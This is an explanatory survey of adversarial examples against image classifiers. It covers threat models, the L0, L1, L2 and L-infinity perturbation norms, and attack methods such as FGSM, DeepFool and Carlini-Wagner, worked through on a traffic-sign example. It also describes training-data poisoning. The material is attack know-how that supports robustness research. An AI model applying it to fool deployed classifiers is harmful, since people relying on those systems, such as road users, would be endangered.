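# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks: sorting attacks by perturbation norm, geometric transformation, intent and attacker influence

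## What an adversarial example is, and the questions the classic taxonomy asks

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong after a change that, to a person, leaves the right answer the same. Most of the research concerns images. For example, a neural network that correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign may label it a speed-limit sign after someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers had fooled simple spam filters in a comparable way by 2004, and the subject grew quickly after two groups independently attacked neural networks in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks.

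The term now also covers rotated pictures, stickers on road signs and even ordinary, unaltered photographs. The classic taxonomy sorts these cases by the size of the change, whether the change moves the picture's content around, whether anyone intended the failure, and whether the attacker can reach the training data or only the finished model's inputs.

Some researchers study such failures for reasons other than defending against attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also discusses rare accidents. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a test on a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find one. Another reason is scientific. A network that beats people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing on altered ones, which suggests that it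 reaches its answers in a very different way from people.

### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

Suppose a car carries a classifier for traffic signs. The camera software crops each sign to 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image x is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score for each class of sign. The scores add up to 1, so they can be read like probabilities, such as 0.92 for stop, 0.05 for yield and the rest spread over the other classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction, written C(x). In a deep neural network, the function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, which contain adjustable numbers called parameters. θ stands for all the parameters together.

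Training sets the network's parameters θ using photographs with known labels and a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x when the correct label is y. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. A photograph of a stop sign that scores 0.92 for stop has a loss of about 0.08, and one that scores 0.05 has a loss of about 3. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. The training algorithm computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers (back-propagation), changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

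Developers test a trained network on labelled photographs kept out of training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. Accuracy reliably predicts how the network will do on later inputs only if they come from the same source as the training and test images. Machine learning generally relies on this assumption, as *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains. An attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the network, so its test accuracy no longer predicts how well it will do.

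The chain rule can also go one step further back, past the first layer to the pixels. The result is 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value, and anyone who has them can work out which small changes to the picture raise the loss fastest. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, set the two procedures next to each other:

- Training: choose θ to minimise the loss L(θ, x, y) over the training images.
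- Attack: hold θ fixed and choose δ, from an allowed set, to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. The allowed set of perturbations must be chosen carefully, because without limits on δ the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of another sign.

### The formal definition

Take an image x whose true label is y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so that C(x) = y. Let S(x) be the perturbation set: all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. An adversarial example for x is any image x′ such that

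x′ ∈ S(x) and C(x′) ≠ y.

The commonest perturbation set is a ball around the original,

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in some norm (a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers) and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. One could equally let S(x) contain every rotation of the photograph by up to 30 degrees.

These formulas don't include human judgment, so they work only if a person would give the label y to everything in the perturbation set. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it fails when the budget is too large. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each may change by up to 1, the set contains every possible image, including clean photographs of speed-limit signs, and a network is right to change its answer on those. In other fields, the size of the change hardly matters. Altered malware must still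 do its damage while the detector classifies it as harmless, but the number of changed bytes may be irrelevant.

Published definitions vary, and some papers drop the requirement that the classifier gets the original right. Serban and colleagues fix no budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, as do Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) in a survey also titled *Adversarial Examples*. This approach is compatible with a fixed budget. If the smallest successful perturbation of a photograph has size 0.4, an adversarial example exists for every budget of 0.4 or more and for no budget below it. A deeper disagreement is over whether an attacker must intend the error. Carlini and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary has designed to cause errors, and Serban and colleagues also require intent, but the formula would hold for an image altered by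 accident too.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little without a threat model, which defines the attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the class y* that the attacker picked. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = y*. Making the car's classifier misread a stop sign as anything else is easier than making it report a speed limit of 100, because more wrong answers count as success.

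Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute directly how its output changes with each pixel. A black-box attacker can only send in images and see the output, which may be the full list of scores or just the winning class. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the network's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, even though such access may look unrealistic for a car on the road. They follow an old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

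An attacker's capabilities include the set of perturbations it may use and the data it can access. They also determine what would refute a defence. If the designers claim protection against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that uses a longer perturbation, or measures length by another norm, does not disprove the claim, though it may show that the claim has little practical value. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates from different threat models should not be ranked together, because they measure different risks.

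The best-known defence grows straight out of the two optimisation problems above. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nested one inside the other:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. At each step, adversarial training searches for the altered versions of the training images that most increase the current network's loss, keeps their correct labels, and updates θ on them. If the search always found the true maximum, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those training images, but real searches only approximate the maximum.

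For this reason, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation set. A stronger attack can always lower this figure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, the same collection of white-box and black-box attacks. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, then 73.10% after testers adapted an attack to its defence.

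Models have become more robust to attack, but slowly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, with a limit on how far any single pixel value could move. By April 2026 the leaderboard's top model reached 73.71% under a limit of that type, though the comparison is rough because the attacks differ. The same model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, while *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 99.44% for an ordinary reference model. *VanillaBench* also finds that adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images considerably when the compared networks share an architecture.

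### Where the categories come from

The categories appear together in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023), a term project at Kyushu University covering work from 2013 to 2020. Kotyan sorts attacks in eleven ways. Eight concern what the attacker knows, which outputs the attacker sees, the goal, whether a person can see the change, whether the attack is digital or physical, whether one perturbation works on many images, the general strategy, and the search method. The other three are the constraint on the perturbation, intention, and the attacker's influence.

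Kotyan's survey gathers distinctions that others had already drawn. Its category of perturbation constraints includes the distance norms common since the discovery papers and geometric transformations, for which Kotyan cites a 2019 study of rotations and other spatial changes by Engstrom and colleagues. The split between intended and unintended failures comes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues. The classification by attacker influence goes back to a security taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2006, though Kotyan cites no source for it.

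Kotyan's formula for an adversarial example is looser than the one above. It requires only that the network's predictions on the original and altered images differ, regardless of the true label or the size of the change. Taken literally, it would include a photograph that the network classified wrongly before the change and correctly after it. The limit on size appears only later, as one of the eleven classifications, which helps explain why this survey treats it as a type of attack while other writers include it in the definition.

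The three classifications have mixed origins and cover separate questions: how the input may change, whether anyone intended the failure, and which data the attacker can reach. The same failure can therefore fall under more than one of them. Not every taxonomy covers all three questions. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life, and they exclude failures without an adversary.

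### Four cases for one traffic-sign classifier

The car's classifier can misclassify a stop sign for at least four reasons. An attacker with access to the camera's output may add faint noise to the image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The sign may lean 25 degrees to the left on a bent post. It may be upright and untampered with, but an old design, half in shadow, and unlike anything in the training set. Or the sign may be ordinary, but months earlier someone added photographs of stop signs labeled "speed limit" to the training data.

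| Case | How may the input change? | Did anyone mean the failure? | Which data can the attacker reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise | Within a budget in a distance norm | Yes | Test inputs only (exploratory) |
| Tilted sign | By a geometric transformation | Depends on who bent the post | Test inputs only, if there is an attacker |
| Odd but untouched sign | No change | No | No attacker |
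| Mislabelled training photos | No change to the test image | Yes, if the labels were wrong on purpose | Training data (causative) |

Only the noise has a clear answer in every column. The tilted sign shows why geometric transformations need their own category. Where a white letter moves onto what was red background, some pixel values change by nearly the full range from 0 to 1, far more than a budget of 0.03 allows, although any driver can still read the word. The sign also shows that intent can't be determined from the image alone, because a lorry that reverses into the post and a vandal who has worked out which angle fools the classifier can produce the same photograph and the same wrong answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues list tilting as an unintended failure, which describes the lorry accident but not the vandalism.

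The untouched sign has no original and no perturbation, so the formal definition does not apply to it, although Siva Kumar and colleagues have an entry for "natural adversarial examples". The mislabelled photographs also fall outside the definition, because the image the car eventually sees is unaltered and the damage is in θ. Kotyan's wording, under which a causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, may not cover this case either, because the person who planted the labels may never come near the car or its camera. Yuan and colleagues summarise the older Berkeley distinction more simply, as whether an attack can poison the training data, and by that test the case is causative.

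## What the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms allow an attacker to change

The faint noise on the stop sign changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. An attacker could also turn only a few pixels from black to white, or make changes of varying sizes along the edges of the letters. The norm and the budget together determine which of these changes are in the perturbation set. Most work uses L2 or L-infinity, while L0 and L1 are usually chosen for changes to only a small part of the picture.

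### Four measures of a perturbation

Let δ₁, …, δ_d be the entries of the perturbation, one for each value in the image. For the car's 32-by-32 colour crops, d is 3,072. The four measures are:

- L0: the number of entries that are not zero
- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of the formula ‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the norm approaches L-infinity.

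L0 counts the non-zero entries in a perturbation. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every entry would double a true norm but leaves this count unchanged. Papers differ in what they count. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. An L0 budget of 10 on a colour image can therefore allow changes to up to 10 colour values or up to 30, depending on whether the paper counts values or pixels.

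The measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders, as three ways of altering the stop-sign image show:

| Change to the 3,072 values | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values move by 0.8 each | 10 | 8 | 2.53 | 0.8 |
| 100 values move by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All values move by 0.01 each | 3,072 | 30.7 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The first change is the smallest by L0 and L1 and the largest by L2 and L-infinity.

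An L0 limit lets an attacker change only a few values, but each by as much as the pixel range allows, which produces isolated specks. An L1 limit caps the total change, and the attacker usually does best to concentrate it on the few values that affect the network most. An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so a change of 0.8 counts 64 times as much toward the limit as a change of 0.1. The best attack therefore spreads over many values, with larger changes where the network is more sensitive.

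Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) note in *Feature Squeezing* that an L-infinity budget doesn't limit the number of altered values, so the attacker can alter all of them by up to the maximum. Such a change can be very faint. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a classifier for ordinary photographs, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest step a standard image file can store.

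The choice of norm also depends on the type of data. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for tasks with binary features, such as whether a program calls a certain system function. Because such a feature can only flip or stay the same, an L-infinity budget below 1 would allow no change, and a budget of 1 would let the attacker flip every feature.

### The shapes of the perturbation sets

For a greyscale image of two pixels, the perturbation sets can be drawn in two dimensions. The horizontal axis shows the change to the first pixel and the vertical axis shows the change to the second, so the original image is at the centre. An L-infinity budget of ε gives a square with sides of length 2ε. An L2 budget of ε gives a circle of radius ε, and an L1 budget of ε gives a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance ε from the centre. An L0 budget of one gives a cross made of the two axes, because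 the attacker can change either pixel by any amount but cannot change both.

At equal ε, the L1 diamond lies inside the L2 circle, which lies inside the L-infinity square. Their areas are 2ε², about 3.14ε² and 4ε², so the choice of norm looks minor in two dimensions. Their boundaries meet at the four points where one pixel changes by ε and the other does not change.

With thousands of pixel values, the shapes still meet at such points but otherwise differ enormously. A corner of the square is 1.41ε from the centre, while a corner of a cube in 3,072 dimensions is about 55.4ε away. The L1 set fills half of the square in two dimensions, a sixth of the cube in three, and 1/d! of the cube in d dimensions. For images with 3,072 pixel values, d! has more than 9,000 digits. Researchers therefore set a separate ε for each norm. The usual L1 budget for images of this size is 12, about 380 times the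 usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

Even with separate budgets, the set of changes allowed under one norm can contain the set allowed under another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows that neither the L1 set nor the L-infinity set contains the other when the L1 budget ε₁ lies between ε∞ and d·ε∞, where d is the number of input values. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on 3,072 values, that range is 0.03 to 96.4, so an L1 budget of 12 is well inside it. The overlap between the two sets can be of little use to an attacker. In the paper's experiments on normally trained networks, no adversarial example from either the L1 or the L-infinity attack fell inside the other norm's set.

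Some perturbations are also outside both sets. Suppose an attacker changes one value by slightly more than 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by just under 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The largest change exceeds the L-infinity budget, and the total change, just over 12, exceeds the L1 budget. The perturbation's L2 length is only about 0.22, well within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. According to a formula used in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021), this is the smallest L2 length possible for a perturbation outside both sets.

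### The shortest way to a straight boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation has an exact formula under each norm. Take a classifier with two classes and the score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x means that each pixel value is multiplied by its own weight and the results are added up. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means "something else". Suppose the image has a score of m > 0, its margin. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image, so the attacker reaches the boundary when w·δ = −m and needs only a hair more to cross it.

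The next step is to find how far a perturbation of a given size can lower the score. The dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*, answers this. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it as the largest value that |w·δ| can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. A perturbation of size ε can therefore lower the score by at most ε‖w‖*. Setting this equal to the margin gives

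smallest ‖δ‖ that reaches the boundary = m / ‖w‖*.

The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The three cases that matter here are easy to work out directly:

- L-infinity: the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Value i contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the total drop is ε‖w‖₁. The dual norm is L1.
- L2: the score falls fastest directly against the weights, at right angles to the boundary. The drop is ε‖w‖₂, and L2 is its own dual.
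- L1: each unit of change to value i lowers the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. The drop is ε‖w‖∞, and the dual norm is L-infinity.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L2 solution as δ = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂² and extends it to other norms. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) includes a short proof of the distance formula for all p ≥ 1.

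For example, if a four-pixel image has a margin of 2 and the weights are (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), the L1 norm of the weights is 5, the L2 norm is √10.5 ≈ 3.24, and the L-infinity norm is 3. The smallest perturbations therefore measure 2/5 = 0.4 in L-infinity, 2/3.24 ≈ 0.62 in L2 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 in L1.

| Attacker minimises | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
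| L2 | (−0.57, 0.19, −0.10, −0.10) | 4 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| L1 | (−0.67, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The perturbation in each row lowers the score by 2 and reaches the same boundary. The L-infinity figure of 0.4 and the L1 figure measure different things, so comparing them does not show that this classifier is weaker against L-infinity attacks than against L1 attacks. L0 has no comparable formula. If pixel values had no limits, changing any one pixel with a non-zero weight could be enough to reach the boundary, so the smallest count would always be one.

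Many deep networks consist of linear pieces. In a network that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the space of images divides into a vast number of regions, and the class scores are linear within each one. The distance to the boundary between two classes is then the gap between their scores divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weights. Croce and Hein explain that this distance is exact if the nearest class boundary is no farther away than the edge of the region. Otherwise it is an approximation, which several attack algorithms recompute at each step.

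The formula also helps explain why faint changes work so well on large images. If all d weights have the same size and their L2 norm is 1, each has size 1/√d and their L1 norm is √d. The L2 distance to the boundary is then m for any image size, but the L-infinity distance is m/√d, which is about m/55 for the car's crops and m/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard network designs before training, the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the image also grows as √d. Its experiments also show a close relationship between average gradient size and vulnerability.

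### When a pixel runs out of room

In the four-pixel example the attacker could move each value any distance, but real pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the image is a uniform mid-grey, with all four values at 0.5. The one-pixel attack needs to lower the first value by 0.67, but it can fall by only 0.5. That takes 1.5 off the score and leaves 0.5 to remove. The second pixel has a weight of −1, so raising it from 0.5 to 1 removes the remaining 0.5. Changing any other single pixel would not be enough, since even the second would have to move by 2. The smallest L0 count therefore rises from one to two.

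The smallest L1 size rises too, from 0.67 to 1, and the smallest L2 size from 0.62 to about 0.65. The L-infinity solution moves each pixel by only 0.4, so it stays within the pixel limits. If the margin were above 2.5, no perturbation could reach the boundary, because pushing all four pixels to their limits lowers the score by only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, account for both cases in their calculation. Where no solution exists, they use the corner of the pixel range closest to the boundary.

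The pixel range matters most for L1, because its usual budget is so large. The simple formula would put all 12 units of change on one value, which can move by at most 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derive the best step for a linear score within the range. This step pushes the value with the largest weight to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. They calculate that, on randomly drawn images, the number of values this changes averages more than twice the budget, or over 24 for a budget of 12, which is still under 1% of the 3,072 values.

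### Converting between norms

For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d ‖δ‖₂

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d ‖δ‖∞.

The left-hand bounds become equalities when only one value changes, and the right-hand bounds when all values change by the same amount. If the attacker changes only k values, k can replace d in the bounds. Since no value can change by more than 1, an L0 budget of k also limits the L1 norm to k and the L2 norm to √k.

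CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, as do the car's crops. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 length of up to 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the common L2 budget of 0.5. If each change is drawn uniformly at random between −8/255 and 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.0, so nearly all of the L-infinity set lies outside the L2 set.

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 may change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L-infinity budget permits, or change every value by 0.009, about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. An L1 budget of 12 allows the attacker to change 12 values across their full range, which gives an L2 length of √12 ≈ 3.46, or to change every value by about one brightness level.

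### Customary budgets

Most papers reuse a small set of budgets so that their results are comparable. The table lists these budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | | | Mądry and colleagues |
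| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | Croce and colleagues for L-infinity and L2; Croce and Hein for L1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 | | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | Croce and colleagues for L-infinity; Croce and Hein for L2 and L1 |

Croce and colleagues say that RobustBench takes these thresholds from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. On MNIST, 0.3 is a big change to a pixel, but a white stroke dimmed to 0.7 still stands out from a black background brightened to 0.3. The budget also has a firm upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell those apart. They make this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

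Within that limit, the choice of budget is largely convention. Nothing about the photographs makes 8/255 a better choice than 7/255 or 9/255. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein chose an L2 budget of 2 partly because robust accuracy there was still "in a reasonable range of 40%", although one of the models they tested had been trained with a budget of 3. A budget of 2 is also almost exactly the radius of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the smallest convex shape containing both their L1 and L-infinity sets. These are sensible reasons for an experimental setup, but they give little evidence of what a person would notice or what a real attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask the designers of a defence to justify any bound they place on the attacker.

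The table has no entry for L0. RobustBench began with L-infinity and L2 because they were the most studied norms, and it listed sparse perturbations, limited by L0 or L1, as candidates for later leaderboards.

### Why a budget needs its norm and pixel scale

A paper that gives only "ε = 0.5" is ambiguous, because the size of the allowed change depends on the norm and the pixel scale. With pixel values from 0 to 1, 0.5 is the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, but in L-infinity it allows the attacker to erase the picture. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is half a brightness level, which is too little to change an ordinary image file.

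Papers measure pixel values on either a 0-to-1 or a 0-to-255 scale. Mądry and colleagues give their MNIST budget as 0.3 on the first scale and their CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on the second, which equals 8/255, or about 0.03, on the first. Carlini and Wagner state that switching a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off counts as a change of 1.0, not 255. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies an L1, L2 or L-infinity budget by 255 and leaves an L0 budget unchanged. Many networks also standardise an image before the first layer by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.03 to the picture becomes 0.12 inside the network, so researchers need to state whether a budget applies before or after standardisation.

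Carlini and Wagner describe L2 in passing as a root-mean-square distance, but their formula adds the squared changes without averaging them. On a CIFAR-10 image the two versions differ by a factor of √3,072, so an L2 length of 0.5 is a root-mean-square change of 0.009 per value. The same L2 length allows a smaller average change in a larger image. Spread evenly, a length of 0.5 changes each value by 2.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, but by a third of a level in a 224-by-224 colour image.

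Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the L2 length of the perturbation by the L2 length of the image, so the result is the same whether pixel values run to 1 or to 255. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the smallest perturbations they found averaged 0.19% of the length of the image.

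## How attacks search for a perturbation under each norm

For a linear classifier, the margin and the dual norm of the weights give the exact size of the smallest successful perturbation. Deep networks have no such formula, so attackers have to search. Researchers published the best-known search algorithms between 2013 and 2017, and the norm largely determines how each one works.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

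A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ y.

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In both cases the pixel values of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The targeted versions require C(x + δ) = y* or minimise the loss for y*.

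A minimum-norm attack estimates how far an image is from the nearest error. Suppose it finds errors at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for three images. The network then withstands the attack on one image at a budget of 0.5 and on two at a budget of 0.3. A single run therefore estimates robustness at every budget. A fixed-budget attack only tests whether there is an error within one particular ε, but it can use all its computation on that test. Adversarial training needs a fixed-budget attack for its inner maximum.

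Neither minimum-norm nor fixed-budget attacks can prove that an image is safe, because both can miss adversarial examples and make a network look safer than it is. A minimum-norm attack that misses a closer example overstates the distance to the nearest one, and a fixed-budget attack that misses an example within its budget overstates robust accuracy.

### The best single step under each norm

Most of these attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written g. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by about g·δ, so the best step of size ε is the δ that makes g·δ as large as possible. This is the linear problem again, with g in place of the weights:

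- L-infinity: δ = ε·sign(g), so only the sign of each slope matters.
- L2: δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, the gradient itself scaled to length ε.
- L1: all of ε goes on the single value with the steepest slope.

With an L0 budget of k, the attacker multiplies each value's slope by how far the value can move, then moves the k values with the largest products to their limits.

The four-pixel image from the linear example illustrates the L-infinity step. All its pixels are 0.5, the weights are (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), and the score s for "stop sign" is 2. Converting the score to a probability with the common formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) gives 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The gradient of the loss is the weights multiplied by −(1 − 0.88), or about (−0.36, 0.12, −0.06, −0.06), and its signs are (−, +, −, −). A step with ε = 0.1 therefore produces the image (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The score falls to 1.5 and the probability to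 0.82, while the loss rises to 0.20.

The classifier still answers "stop sign", so this attack has failed. With ε = 0.5 the same step gives (0, 1, 0, 0), a score of −0.5 and a wrong answer. The other norms produce different steps from the same gradient:

| Norm limited to 0.1 | Step | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.50 |
| L2 | (−0.093, 0.031, −0.015, −0.015) | 0.32 |
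| L1 | (−0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

For this classifier, one step is exact because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a deep network, the slopes change with the image, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### L2: from penalties to logits

One of the two groups that attacked neural networks in 2013 set out to find the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, could not hand the condition C(x + δ) = y* directly to an optimiser, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and offers no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty. In the notation of a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the problem becomes

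minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(θ, x + δ, y*).

The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalised. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and keeps its class. A value that is too small lets the attack succeed, but with a larger change than necessary. Szegedy's group therefore solved the problem for many values of c, each time using a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel in range. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients.

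The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all six small MNIST models reported. For the two networks with two hidden layers each, the average root-mean-square change was 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, or L2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in these two networks. The errors therefore came from the direction of the change, and testing with random noise would have missed them.

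The method was slow. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues sped up the search with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear at the current image. For each wrong class, DeepFool computes the gap f′ between that class's score and the original class's score, along with the gradient w′ of the gap. The class with the smallest |f′|/‖w′‖₂ has the nearest estimated boundary, and the attack moves there:

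step = (|f′| / ‖w′‖₂²) w′.

It then recomputes the gaps and gradients and repeats until the class changes. At the end it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Against the Network in Network classifier on CIFAR-10, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length and took 1.1 seconds each to compute. The 2013 method's averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. Because DeepFool runs until the predicted class changes, the paper compares perturbation sizes and reports no success rates. It also states that the search is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

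In 2016 Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and changed the loss. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ among the classes i ≠ y* − Z(x′) for y*, −κ ).

Z(x′) contains the logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step (the softmax) turns into probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero as soon as the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. After that, making the network more confident in the target no longer reduces the penalty, so the optimiser only shrinks δ. A larger κ pushes the target's logit above the others by a margin. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value.

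Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, led to changes about 25% larger on average on MNIST with the same pixel method. A confident network's probabilities barely change around the original image but change steeply near the boundary. In one measurement, the average gradient grew from about a millionth to about a half along the way. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when it makes the distance term negligible. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c works throughout.

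Carlini and Wagner tested their L2 attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with target classes picked at random. It succeeded every time, with average L2 changes of 1.76, 0.33 and 0.96. Spread evenly, the CIFAR-10 change shifts each colour value by about 1.5 of its 256 levels, so rounding to whole levels can undo an attack. The reported successes were measured after rounding. Without a fixed target, the average change on ImageNet was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

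### L-infinity: one step, then many

The four-pixel calculation above is an example of the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient that the previous formulas call g. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where the step is exact, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same budget caused an 89.4% error rate in a deeper MNIST network, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 the rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1. That budget applies to images already rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable with the customary 8/255.

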